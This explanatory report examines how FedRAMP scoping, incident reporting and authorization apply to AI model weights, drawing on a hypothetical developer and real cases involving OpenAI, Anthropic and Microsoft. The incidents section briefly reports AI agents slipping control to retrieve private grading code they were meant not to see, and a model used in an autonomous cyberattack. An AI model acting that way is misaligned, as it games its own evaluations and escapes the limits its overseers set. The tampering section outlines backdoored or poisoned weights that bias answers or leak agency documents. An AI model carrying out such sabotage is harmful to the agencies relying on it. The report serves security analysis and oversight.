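Under FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), a provider must identify every information resource that is likely to handle federal customer data or to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of that data. The certification covers only these resources, which make up the "cloud service offering".

Most terms in the rule are broad. FedRAMP (2026) takes its definition of "information resource" from federal law, where the term covers personnel, equipment, funds, information and technology. A provider's employees and written policies therefore count along with its servers. "Handle" means any possible action with information, from viewing it to deleting it. "Likely" means "a reasonable degree of probability based on context", which leaves a lot of room for judgment.

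"Federal customer data" is narrower. FedRAMP limits it to the electronic material that agencies and their users put into a service, whether they upload it, keep it there or provide it some other way. For an AI service, that would be prompts, attached documents and saved conversations. It leaves out account information, telemetry and similar metadata that the provider generates. (Metadata still belongs in the assessment if it meets the scope rule. A log full of login tokens might, because someone could use the tokens to open an agency's conversations.)

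In a note to the definition of federal customer data, FedRAMP says the term "ONLY ever refers to data owned by federal agency customers". A developer's model weights normally belong to the developer, so they aren't federal customer data, however valuable they are. The assessment covers them only if they handle an agency's data or are likely to affect it.

FedRAMP also warns providers that a contract with a particular agency may require them to protect more than this. An agency could presumably add a clause about model weights, but the developer would be making that promise only to that agency, and the certification would not be evidence that the developer had kept it.

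### The provider draws the line

The provider decides what belongs to the offering and documents the decision in its certification package. FedRAMP wants the offering defined "narrowly enough to avoid unnecessary review of components" that don't affect the service's security. An early draft of the rule, FedRAMP's *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard* (2025), said more bluntly that resources that neither handle federal information nor are likely to affect it "should be excluded".

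There are good reasons to keep the scope narrow. If assessors had to examine every laptop, companies would pay for a lot of testing unrelated to agency data, and many wouldn't apply. But a narrow scope is also cheaper for providers, so they have a reason to leave out anything they can plausibly call irrelevant.

The provider can't freely choose what to leave out of the assessment. It must explain how information flows through everything in the offering and give each part a security category, so an assessor may notice if something is missing. If the service relies on outside resources that could affect federal customer data, the provider must also explain why it uses them and how it limits the risk.

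A provider may add a supplement to its package that describes resources outside the offering. It must clearly mark this material and keep it separate, and FedRAMP specifies that the resources described "will not be FedRAMP Certified". FedRAMP's examples of suitable material include security documents for apps and "supplemental marketing collateral". An AI developer could include an outside review of the security of its model weights. An agency official might learn a lot from that review, but the certification would not help the official judge it.

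### An invented developer

Tarn is an imaginary company that makes a large language model. It produces the weights on a training cluster, a building full of specialized chips, and keeps them in a central store. Researchers load copies onto their workstations for experiments. The store also supplies two services that run the model for customers. One is commercial and open to anyone, and the other is for government agencies and has its own servers, logins and administrators. Tarn doesn't train on agency data, and it wants a FedRAMP certification for the government service only.

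| Part of Tarn | In scope? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Government service | Yes | It processes agencies' prompts and files |
| Central weight store | Debatable | It holds no agency data, but someone could alter a file there that the government service later loads |
| Training cluster | Debatable, probably out | It holds no agency data, but sabotage during training could survive into the finished model |
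| Research workstations | Usually out | They neither handle agency data nor feed anything into the government service |
| Commercial service | Out if it is truly separate | It handles other customers' data |

The assessment covers the copy of the weights on the government service, because the model processes every prompt an agency sends. It also covers the people who administer the servers. Assessors would look at who can log in and what each person can do, which probably makes that copy harder to steal, even if nobody examines the logins for that purpose.

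It is harder to decide whether the central store is in scope. If the government service loads whatever file the store sends, anyone who can change the file can change how the model treats an agency's data, so the store ought to be in scope. But Tarn could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights when it approves them and have the government service check each file against it, so that an altered file would fail the check. Tarn could then argue that the store is no longer likely to affect agency data, and that the assessors should instead look at the systems that record and check the fingerprint.

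A fingerprint wouldn't catch sabotage in the training cluster, because if someone slipped malicious examples into the training data, the weights would already be bad when Tarn approved them. But a rule that covered everything that shaped the model would extend to whoever wrote or sold the training data, and FedRAMP surely doesn't intend that. Tarn would argue that such sabotage is too unlikely to count. An assessor might disagree, particularly if Tarn were careless about who could use the cluster.

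Whether the assessment covers the workstations depends on what they connect to. A researcher who can read files from the store, but can't change them or reach the government service, can't affect an agency's data. If an engineer also used a workstation to administer the government service, it would be in scope. Otherwise Tarn can leave the workstations out, even though they hold the same weights as everything else and a thief can steal whichever copy is least protected.

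The commercial service runs the same model for other customers. Any part it shares with the government service, such as a login system, would be in scope. The rest would not, sometimes even when federal employees use it. FedRAMP excludes public AI chatbots that agencies use only with public or non-sensitive information. Similarly, it covers a coding assistant that works on restricted code but not one that works on public code. Coverage depends on how the agency uses the service, so Tarn can have federal users on a service that no FedRAMP assessor has examined.

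### Tampering and copying

It is debatable whether Tarn's store and cluster belong in scope. The reason to include them is almost entirely the risk that someone will change the weights, rather than copy them.

An intruder could retrain the model slightly and get the altered weights into the government service. The model might then favor one company whenever an agency asks it to compare bids, or leave a security hole in the code it writes. If the agency lets it send email, it might forward confidential documents to the intruder. These are harms to the agency and its information, so the rule covers whatever Tarn relies on to keep the weights unaltered.

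An altered model could corrupt data that plainly belongs to an agency, because agencies store the model's answers in the service as part of their conversations and ask the model to edit files they have uploaded. This weakens a strict reader's possible objection that a biased comparison of bids doesn't damage "federal customer data", as FedRAMP's final wording defines it, because the agency didn't supply the model's answer. The objection wouldn't apply to the 2025 draft, which referred to "federal information", a term that in Circular A-130 includes information created for the government.

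If the intruder only copies the weights, none of this happens. The thief might still use the copy to find ways of tricking the service into revealing data, as with the permit assistant. Tarn would have to judge whether that made harm to agency data "likely", and could reasonably decide that it didn't.

Tampering and theft also require different defenses. A fingerprint check catches an altered file but doesn't stop a thief from reading an intact one. Making the store read-only keeps Tarn's researchers from altering the weights but not from copying them. Backups let Tarn restore the correct weights after sabotage, but each backup is another copy to steal. Tarn could therefore satisfy an assessor about tampering while leaving theft as easy as before, or slightly easier. Some measures help against both, such as giving fewer people access to the store.

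### When agency data is in the weights

Copying a model's weights does threaten an agency if the developer has trained the model on the agency's data. Say a benefits agency pays Tarn to fine-tune (further train) a copy of the model on old case files. Stealing the fine-tuned weights could expose federal customer data such as names and medical details, so the assessment must cover every place Tarn stores those weights. It must also cover the machines that did the fine-tuning, because they handled the case files.

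FedRAMP (2025) addressed this problem in August 2025, when it set conditions for AI providers seeking priority in its queue. Providers had to guarantee that "any model information from training on customer data" would stay in the customer's environment unless the customer authorized its release. This requirement applied only to providers seeking priority, but it shows that FedRAMP can impose a condition on model weights when it sees a risk to agency data in them.

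The condition protects the agency, and any benefit to the developer is incidental. Developers often save the results of fine-tuning as a small add-on file that is useless without the original model. Tarn could keep the add-on only inside the government service and leave the original weights on its researchers' workstations without making the agency's case files less safe.

### When an agency runs the model itself

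Tarn might instead deliver the weights to an agency that wants to run the model on its own computers. Software that a provider delivers for installation on agency systems is outside FedRAMP, as long as the provider doesn't share responsibility for operating it. The same goes for software that an agency installs and runs in its own account at a commercial cloud host. FedRAMP covers the host, but the agency is responsible for the software it runs there.

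The weights are then part of the agency's system, and the agency's own ATO covers them. The agency's staff control who can copy the file, and Tarn's certification for its government service is no evidence of how well they do this. Under the 2025 draft, any part of Tarn's cloud that controlled or communicated with the installed software could still be in scope if it handled or was likely to affect federal information. An update server might qualify, since an attacker who took it over could send the agency a corrupted model.

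### Would Tarn have to report a theft?

FedRAMP's incident reporting rules follow the same logic as its scope rule. FedRAMP uses the legal definition of an "incident", which includes anything that unlawfully jeopardizes the confidentiality of information, so the theft of Tarn's weights would be an incident. But it would be a "FedRAMP Reportable Incident" only if it affected, or was likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data.

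FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* leaves that judgment to the provider, who must make it promptly. If the answer is no, the provider doesn't have to tell FedRAMP or its agency customers anything. If the answer is yes, the provider rates the incident from N1 to N5 by its likely effect on agencies. For an incident rated N3 or above, a Class C provider has one hour to send a first report, and a Class D provider has fifteen minutes. A provider that doesn't promptly rate an incident must treat it as an N5.

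Tarn's obligations would therefore depend on which copy the thief took. If it came from a research workstation, Tarn would have nothing to report under these rules, even if the theft ruined the company. If the thief broke into the government service, Tarn would probably have to report the intrusion, because the machines there process agencies' prompts. Agencies might then hear about the weights too, but only because the thief had come close to their data. Tarn would also have to report the theft of weights fine-tuned on case files, wherever it kept them, and the discovery of altered weights in the government service.

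The old rule was broader. FedRAMP's *RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures*, which proposed the change, quotes the earlier requirement to report any suspected or confirmed incident with "actual or potential loss of confidentiality, integrity, or availability of the cloud service". Stealing the weights from a certified service could arguably have counted as a loss of the service's confidentiality, regardless of what happened to agency data. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the new rule also replaces "potential" harm with "likely" harm, which appears to limit reporting further.

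In practice, agencies may not have lost much. FedRAMP admitted that providers hadn't consistently followed the old procedures, which it called broad and often unclear, and that most certified providers rarely reported incidents. Agencies could well get more information from a narrower duty if providers comply with it. For model weights, though, an official could at least cite the old wording.

The new rule has applied to new 20x certifications since July 4, 2026. Providers with older certifications may adopt it now and must from January 2027, with some time to transition. Certified providers will also have to send agencies a quarterly report that, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, either lists the incidents they reported or attests that there were none. If thieves had copied Tarn's weights from its research network the week before, Tarn could still truthfully sign that attestation. Its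 FedRAMP certification would not require it to disclose the theft, though another law or a contract might.

### OpenAI's government versions

OpenAI's arrangement looks much like Tarn's. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a FedRAMP 20x Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and for its API platform, which lets programmers connect their own software to OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, the authorization covers separate versions of the products that ordinary companies buy under those names.

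A bank that buys the ordinary ChatGPT Enterprise is not using the version that FedRAMP certified. OpenAI's *product compliance status* page lists "ChatGPT FedRAMP" and "OpenAI API FedRAMP" as separate products, and OpenAI runs them with tighter access restrictions than the standard versions. Agencies have to send all their API requests to a special government endpoint, which supports only seven methods. The web version of ChatGPT FedRAMP offers little besides chat, and it searches stored copies of web pages instead of the live web. OpenAI hasn't yet made its image, speech and life-science models available in the FedRAMP versions. A customer moving from the commercial ChatGPT Enterprise needs a new workspace and can transfer conversations but not uploaded files.

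OpenAI offers agencies every flagship GPT model that is in its commercial API. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the GPT-5.6 models arrived in August, weeks after one of them had been involved in an autonomous cyberattack. Some of OpenAI's most valuable model weights therefore presumably run in both the government and commercial services, but the certification covers only the government service.

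OpenAI doesn't train on customers' data in these versions, and none of the seven API methods is for fine-tuning, so the exception for weights that contain agency data is unlikely to matter much. Readers can't tell from the announcement what OpenAI decided about its equivalents of Tarn's weight store and training cluster. Agencies can look it up in the minimum assessment scope, which OpenAI includes in the material it offers them for review.

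### Claude in other companies' clouds

Anthropic has taken a different route. Every FedRAMP-certified way of using its Claude models runs through another company's environment, and Anthropic's own cloud products are not certified:

| Offering | Whose environment | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock, government cloud | Amazon's | FedRAMP High |
| Claude on Google Cloud Vertex AI, with Assured Workloads | Google's | FedRAMP High |
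| Claude for Government | Palantir's | FedRAMP High |
| Claude Enterprise | Anthropic's | Not certified, in process |
| Claude API, bought from Anthropic | Anthropic's | Not certified |

Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (June 2025) announced that Claude models were "approved for use" in FedRAMP High workloads in Amazon's government cloud. FedScoop's *Claude, Llama can now be used with highly sensitive data* stated more clearly that Amazon had received the approval and could now offer Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama to agencies there. Anthropic doesn't dispute this. Its *Claude for government* explains that AI models are "software components, not cloud services", and that customers rely on the hosting platform for compliance.

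Llama and Claude received the same High authorization on the same day, although Meta publishes Llama's weights for anyone to download and Anthropic keeps Claude's secret. The authorization therefore can't have depended on keeping a model's weights secret. Treating the two models alike was sensible, because Amazon can protect an agency's prompts equally well whichever model processes them.

Amazon authorizes each Claude model separately, and the list keeps changing. According to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026), government security teams that pass verification could use Claude Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 through Amazon by the end of November. For each model, the assessment applies to Amazon's service, including the servers that run the model. It would be a stretch to extend it to the place where Anthropic trained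 the model or to its researchers' laptops.

Claude for Government is Anthropic's product, but it runs inside Palantir's certified environment, an arrangement Palantir sells to other software companies as FedStart. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude for Government* names a Palantir service as the holder of the authorization and the firm Schellman as the assessor, so officials have to look under Palantir to find the product in the FedRAMP Marketplace. Anthropic describes Claude for Government as "logically isolated" from its commercial customers, which usually means separated by software and not necessarily by hardware.

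This product probably involves Anthropic's staff more than the Amazon route does. Anthropic's *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* promises that sensitive operations on the company's side require approval from two people. If those operations include access to the weights, the rule would make it harder for one dishonest employee to copy them from this service. The weights are also valuable, since Anthropic usually adds new models shortly after their commercial release. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026) reported in September that agencies could already use that model.

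Claude's FedRAMP High labels come mainly from assessments of Amazon, Google and Palantir. ChatGPT is available only at Moderate, but that label comes from an assessment of a service that OpenAI runs itself. The difference in labels therefore doesn't show that Anthropic is more secure than OpenAI, and OpenAI's lower label may be more informative about how the developer behaves.

Anthropic is now seeking its own FedRAMP certification for Claude Enterprise, at the Moderate level through 20x. The FedRAMP Marketplace lists the company's entry as "Not yet certified" and its class as unknown. Government bodies can buy the product in the meantime. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels of government* (2026) announced a 40 percent discount in October on Claude Enterprise and the API as well as Claude for Government, so a purchasing agreement with GSA doesn't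 mean that FedRAMP has certified a product. Anthropic recommends Claude Enterprise only for government uses that don't require FedRAMP.

Claude Enterprise runs on Anthropic's commercial infrastructure, so a certification for it would bring assessors into systems that Anthropic operates for its ordinary customers. Anthropic would have to decide for itself whether its storage for model weights is likely to affect an agency's data.

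## How closely does the official's decision follow the security evidence?

Officials weigh more than the assessment results before signing an authorization. Outsiders rarely learn how much the results counted, because agencies keep authorization packages private. Microsoft's GCC High is an exception, because in March 2026 ProPublica published an investigation of how the service won its approval. The investigation drew on internal FedRAMP memos, emails and meeting minutes, and on interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

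### Microsoft's GCC High

Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) is a suite of Microsoft office services, including email and Teams meetings, for customers with sensitive government information. The Justice and Energy departments use it, as do companies that develop weapons. The government has said that a leak of this information could do "severe or catastrophic" harm, which is how FIPS 199 describes high impact.

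The Justice Department approved GCC High before FedRAMP did, because on the agency path the sponsor's ATO comes first. An outside firm assessed the service, the department's staff did their own evaluation, and in early 2020 Melinda Rogers, then the deputy chief information officer, authorized it. The department soon deployed it widely. FedRAMP's review began only that April.

FedRAMP's reviewers wanted diagrams showing where data is encrypted and decrypted as it travels between Microsoft's servers. An email may pass through many servers, and each often has to decrypt it to process it, then encrypt it again before sending it on. An intruder who gets to the email while it's unencrypted can read it. Microsoft said that drawing the diagrams for every service would be too hard, and the reviewers suggested starting with just email. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper that described its encryption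 strategy but didn't show where encryption and decryption happened.

The reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail. John Bergin, who handled the matter for Microsoft, told ProPublica that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, so "there was always something missing". Both accounts may be partly true. People familiar with Microsoft's technology said its own engineers had struggled to map the products, which rest on decades-old code.

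Providers hire and pay their own assessors. Microsoft hired Coalfire and Kratos, and a former FedRAMP reviewer said both had privately admitted that they could hardly get the information they needed for a proper assessment. Kratos denies that it would ever approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and it stands by its recommendation of Microsoft's GCC High.

FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review in October 2023, after 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions. Microsoft would have to start over if it still wanted approval. At a meeting that December, Bergin argued that FedRAMP should accept what the Justice Department and the assessor had found. Rogers, by then the department's chief information officer, backed him.

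Pete Waterman, who became FedRAMP's director in the summer of 2024, restarted the review with a new team. The team set aside the argument about diagrams and tried to examine other evidence, but it finished reviewing only two of the suite's many services, email and Teams. It found problems in those two that it called "fundamental", including in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

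That sentence describes what the reviewers knew. They hadn't shown that GCC High as a whole was insecure, and they had never managed to examine most of it. But slow repairs are a real defect, and an earlier reviewer had told the Justice Department that whenever the team got to see inside part of the system, it found a problem. The unexamined services therefore probably had problems too.

### Why FedRAMP approved it anyway

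FedRAMP authorized GCC High on December 26, 2024. The team explained in its summary that rejecting Microsoft would have affected several agencies that already relied on the service. It judged it a "better value" to approve the service with conditions for continued oversight. ProPublica later reported, in an article about AI, that FedRAMP approved the service partly because the program lacked the resources to continue the review.

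Agencies were already using GCC High because FedRAMP's rules let them deploy it during the review. Other agencies took the Justice Department's approval as a sign that the service met federal standards. Defense contractors bought it because the Pentagon required their cloud products to meet FedRAMP's standards, and Microsoft marketed GCC High as meeting them. By 2024, a refusal would have disrupted far more work than in 2020, so the case for approval grew stronger the longer FedRAMP's questions went unanswered.

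If most of the officials who authorized GCC High relied on the Justice Department's decision, the number of agencies using it adds little evidence of its security beyond that decision. FedRAMP's approval also adds less evidence than it normally would, because FedRAMP based it partly on the product's widespread use.

FedRAMP attached a cover report to its approval, listing the package's deficiencies and warning that the service carried unknown risks. It urged agencies to study the package carefully and take questions directly to Microsoft. An official who opened the package would have seen this, but a customer who saw only the word "authorized" would not.

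Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation" throughout, had fixed problems "where possible", and had since met the conditions of the approval. It also said FedRAMP had never shared the team's harsh findings with it. When ProPublica read them to Bergin, he called them "pretty damning". Rogers, who now works for Microsoft, stands by her authorization. According to the company, she thinks FedRAMP wrongly dismissed her department's evaluation.

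The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, didn't answer written questions about GCC High. It said the program had made significant reforms since 2020 and now had stronger oversight. But FedRAMP has only about two dozen employees to provide that oversight and an annual budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade, according to ProPublica.

The Justice Department's own evidence also had a gap. The department bars people who aren't US citizens from helping to maintain its systems unless it grants a waiver. In 2025 its officials learned from ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft used engineers based in China to service the department's cloud systems, including GCC High. Microsoft has since stopped using China-based engineers on government systems. It acknowledges that the security plan it gave the department didn't mention foreign engineers, but says it told Justice officials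 about them before 2020. If Microsoft's account is right, officials knew something important that later readers couldn't have learned from the plan.

GCC High came through the agency path, which FedRAMP now calls a legacy path and allows only for the older Rev5 certification. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications in June 2027. Existing ones stay active until at least the end of 2028, unless the provider loses its certification or FedRAMP receives other instructions. Under the newer 20x certification, FedRAMP can review a service before any agency authorizes it, so there is less chance that the agency that reviewed the product first already depends on it.

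### How weaknesses stay open

Most approvals are less dramatic than GCC High's, but officials routinely approve services with unfixed weaknesses. Until 2026, providers recorded these weaknesses in plans of action and milestones, which in principle committed them to fixing each one by a set date. The list of accepted weaknesses that replaced these plans does not include that commitment.

FedRAMP defines an accepted vulnerability as one that the provider "does not intend to fully mitigate or remediate". The definition also includes any vulnerability that the provider hasn't dealt with, or won't deal with, before a maximum overdue period ends. A vulnerability can therefore become "accepted" because engineers decided it wasn't worth fixing or because they didn't get to it in time.

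This use of the word is easy to confuse with an official's acceptance of risk, but a provider can put a flaw on the list without any agency agreeing to it. An agency accepts the resulting risk only when its official authorizes, or keeps authorizing, a system that uses the service. The agency needs someone to keep reading the list after the official signs, because the provider could add a serious flaw a month later.

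The list may also omit flaws that matter to the provider. FedRAMP treats a flaw as "fully mitigated" when it remains but the provider has made either the likelihood of exploitation or the potential impact on agencies negligible. Suppose Tarn, the imaginary AI developer, has a backup server in its government service that holds agencies' saved conversations and a copy of the model weights, and a flaw lets intruders download files from it. Tarn moves the conversations elsewhere but leaves the weights. The potential impact on agencies is now negligible, so Tarn could apparently call the flaw fully mitigated and leave it off the list, even though a thief could still use it to copy the weights.

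The new list is more candid than a plan full of repairs that nobody expects to happen. FedRAMP also now expects providers to look for all potential weaknesses, well beyond the traditional monthly scans, so a long list may come from a company that searches hard. A short one could mean good security or a careless search, and outsiders who can't see the package don't even know how long the list is. Most of the new rules aren't mandatory for older Rev5 certifications until January 2027, so some packages probably still contain the old plans.

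### The Pentagon and Claude

Officials can also reject a product that has passed its security assessments. By March 2026, Amazon's FedRAMP High government cloud had offered Anthropic's Claude models for about nine months. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude in military operations since 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On March 3, its secretary, Pete Hegseth, nonetheless determined that buying AI from Anthropic posed a supply-chain risk to national security.

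The dispute began over Anthropic's contract terms, which prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion, reports that the department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

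Hegseth excluded a supplier under a procurement law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, rather than by denying an ATO. An authorizing official who denies an ATO has reviewed a particular system and found its risk unacceptable. Hegseth's decision applied across the department, so an office with a valid ATO for a system that used Claude would still have had to remove Claude.

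On September 25, 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation 2–1. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk. The department had relied largely on a memo by Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary. At a hearing in May, Judge Karen Henderson said Michael had written that Anthropic had a bad motive and could not be trusted, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

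An ordinary assessment would reveal little about a supplier's motives. Assessors check whether intruders or a rogue employee could tamper with a service, and mostly assume the company intends to deliver what it promised. If the company itself is the suspected threat, its security controls don't help, because the company operates them. Customers can't easily check the product either. Axios reported that two of the judges at the hearing raised the Pentagon's concern that Claude is opaque. One of them, Gregory Katsas, added that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today", so a favorable assessment of the current model would soon be out of date.

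Judges have questioned whether anyone had good reason to suspect Anthropic. Henderson, who later dissented, said at the same hearing that she saw no evidence of maliciousness and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Hegseth had also designated the company under a different law, and in March the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued a preliminary injunction against that designation, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief. The court later called the government's record of its reasons "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

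According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court's majority held that Hegseth had stayed within his authority in saying no, because balancing the risks of a new technology was his responsibility. The majority did not certify that Claude is dangerous. It left Hegseth much the same discretion that an authorizing official has.

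Mission need affected this decision too. The Pentagon required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it. This makes more sense as a temporary acceptance of risk, like the grants portal's seven-month authorization, than as a contradiction, as Anthropic described it. Still, it suggests the Pentagon didn't think the danger was immediate.

Civilian agencies could meanwhile keep buying the same developer's products, including at the discount Anthropic announced with the General Services Administration in October.

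Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation remains in force in the meantime. The Pentagon's stated worry was about whether it could trust Anthropic itself, so the designation is no evidence about whether thieves could copy Claude's weights.

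### The case for accepting risk

Even after GCC High, officials should be able to sign an authorization before the evidence is complete. Every large system has unfixed flaws and unanswered questions, so an official who waited for certainty would approve nothing. Agencies would then keep their old systems, which also have flaws. The Justice Department saw the cloud as an improvement on the government's own data centers. If it was right, rejecting GCC High in 2020 might have left court and law enforcement records less safe.

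Under NIST's framework, officials are supposed to weigh the security risk against the harm a refusal can do, such as delaying grants or cutting investigators off from their email. If they authorize the system, at least a named official has to answer for the remaining risk.

The General Services Administration defends FedRAMP's role on similar grounds. It told ProPublica that the program exists "to ensure agencies have sufficient information to make these risk decisions", not to decide whether a service is secure enough. Agencies know their own missions and can judge how much risk they can tolerate.

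This defense works well for the grants portal. Its official knew what the flaw was, who could reach it and how long the repair would take. With GCC High, by contrast, a reviewer told the Justice Department, "We can't even quantify the unknowns." Officials who can't estimate how likely a breach is or how much harm it would do can still decide, and may have to, but they are mostly weighing a known need for the service against a guess about its risk.

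GCC High also seems to fail the General Services Administration's test. The 2024 team wrote that the gaps in Microsoft's documentation "impair the ability to make informed risk decisions". FedRAMP passed the service on to agencies with a warning, but ProPublica found that agencies often lack the staff for a thorough review. Tony Sager, a former computer scientist at the National Security Agency, called the result "security theater". That seems too harsh for the whole system, since the reviewers found and recorded real problems, but it is a fairer description of how customers treat the label.

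Even a sound approval depends on what the official compared the service with. The Justice Department could reasonably prefer GCC High to its aging data centers even if both were weak, as long as GCC High was the stronger of the two. Someone who wants to know whether a vendor can keep a secret from a capable attacker needs to know how strong the service's defenses are, not just whether they are better than those of the system it replaced.

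## Have companies with authorized services lost their own secrets?

Hackers stole secrets from Microsoft and Okta while both companies had services with FedRAMP authorizations, which are now called certifications. OpenAI announced its own authorization in April 2026, and that July it lost control of AI agents, which then retrieved code it had meant to keep from them. The losses differed a great deal, and only some involved government data.

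| Incident | Authorized at the time | What the company lost |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | Microsoft 365 Government Community Cloud (Moderate) | A key for signing login tokens |
| Microsoft, disclosed in 2024 | The same service | Internal email and some source code |
| Okta, December 2022 | Okta Identity Cloud (Moderate) | Source code |
| Okta, autumn 2023 | Okta's Moderate platform and Okta for Government High (High) | A password, and through it customers' support files |
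| OpenAI, July 2026 | Government versions of ChatGPT Enterprise and the API (Moderate) | Private grading code, retrieved by its own agents |

### Microsoft's signing key

When someone logs in to cloud email, the provider issues a token, a short piece of data that identifies that person to the mail servers. The provider signs each token with a secret key, and the servers accept any token with a valid signature. Anyone who has the key can therefore make tokens in other people's names and read their mail without a password.

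Beginning in May 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into the Microsoft Exchange Online mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, including the Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of federal officials and private experts, linked the group to the Chinese government.

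Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail, and had planned to retire it in March 2021. But the company replaced these keys by hand, and in 2021 it stopped replacing them after the manual process contributed to a large outage. It had no alert to warn staff about old keys, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

A consumer key should never have given access to government mail. At customers' request, Microsoft had begun publishing its active consumer and business keys in one place, but it hadn't properly updated its token-checking software to tell the two kinds apart. As a result, Exchange Online, its mail service for organizations, would accept a token for a diplomat's account signed with a key meant for Hotmail. The Board concluded that the hackers could have opened essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

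When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had got the key, although it had drawn up 46 hypotheses. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that records what a program had in memory when it failed. Microsoft soon realized that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it took six months to correct the announcement. It also suspects that the theft is connected to a 2021 intrusion, in which the same group entered its corporate network through the device of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought. If so, the group may have had the key for almost two years before anyone noticed.

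### Was the key within the assessed scope?

The FedRAMP Marketplace entry *Microsoft 365 Government Community Cloud & Supporting Services* dates that service's certification to November 20, 2014. The key was created in 2016, so Microsoft already had an authorized service whenever the theft took place.

It is less clear whether the stolen government mail was in that service. The Cyber Safety Review Board said that the State Department had bought a Microsoft license designed for government agencies, but it didn't name the FedRAMP package behind either department's email. One or both departments might have been using GCC High, which FedRAMP didn't authorize until December 2024.

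In a letter that July, Senator Ron Wyden (2023) asked for the Board to investigate, and in particular to examine why the outside audits required for FedRAMP hadn't discovered what he called Microsoft's negligence. He assumed that FedRAMP's assessors had had a chance to catch the problem.

The key may have been outside the assessment, because it belonged to a consumer login system that agencies had no reason to use. In that respect it was like the commercial service of Tarn, the imaginary AI developer. Microsoft's package is private, so outsiders can't check whether it covered the consumer keys. But if Microsoft believed the two login systems were separate, it had a good reason to leave the consumer one out. FedRAMP's current scope rule came later and has the same weakness, because a provider can include only what it knows could affect agency data.

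It is harder to argue that the faulty token check was outside the scope of an assessment. The check was part of how Exchange Online controlled access, so anyone assessing that service could reasonably have examined it. Apparently no one found the flaw before the hackers did.

Another possible answer is that the assessors did what the rules required. The Board found that the government's compliance requirements didn't consistently call for good practice in managing keys or issuing tokens. Wyden argued that federal guidelines already directed organizations to replace keys more often than Microsoft did. Both could be right, since a guideline can exist without assessors having to check every key a company owns against it.

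The Board recommended that NIST revise its catalogue of controls to deal better with attacks on cloud login systems. It also wanted FedRAMP to identify extra security requirements for the critical parts of widely used services.

The Board learned more about these defenses by asking the large cloud providers how they would stop this kind of attack. Google, for example, had rebuilt its login system after a 2009 break-in that investigators have tied to the same hackers. It now relies as much as possible on tokens that it records in a database when it issues them, so a forged token would have no matching record. The Board found that other providers had safeguards Microsoft lacked, and it called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". An agency couldn't have learned any of this from a service's "Moderate" authorization.

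### How a key differs from model weights

The Storm-0558 case is the best argument that agencies should care about a vendor's secrets, because the theft of one signing key exposed a great deal of government email. The key was worth stealing because it gave access to that email, so FedRAMP can require providers to guard their signing keys while staying within its purpose of protecting agency data. Model weights are valuable in themselves, so this reasoning doesn't automatically extend to them.

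Microsoft could also cancel the key, whereas a developer can't cancel a stolen copy of its weights. After Microsoft canceled the key on June 24, 2023, any new token signed with it had to be a forgery, which helped investigators trace what the hackers were doing.

The State Department noticed the theft only because the hackers used the key on Microsoft's servers. The department had paid extra for logs that record who opens which mailbox, and its analysts had written an alert called "Big Yellow Taxi" to flag unusual access. The Commerce Department hadn't bought those logs and learned of the intrusion from Microsoft a week later. Someone who stole a model's weights could run them on their own computers without using any system that a customer monitors.

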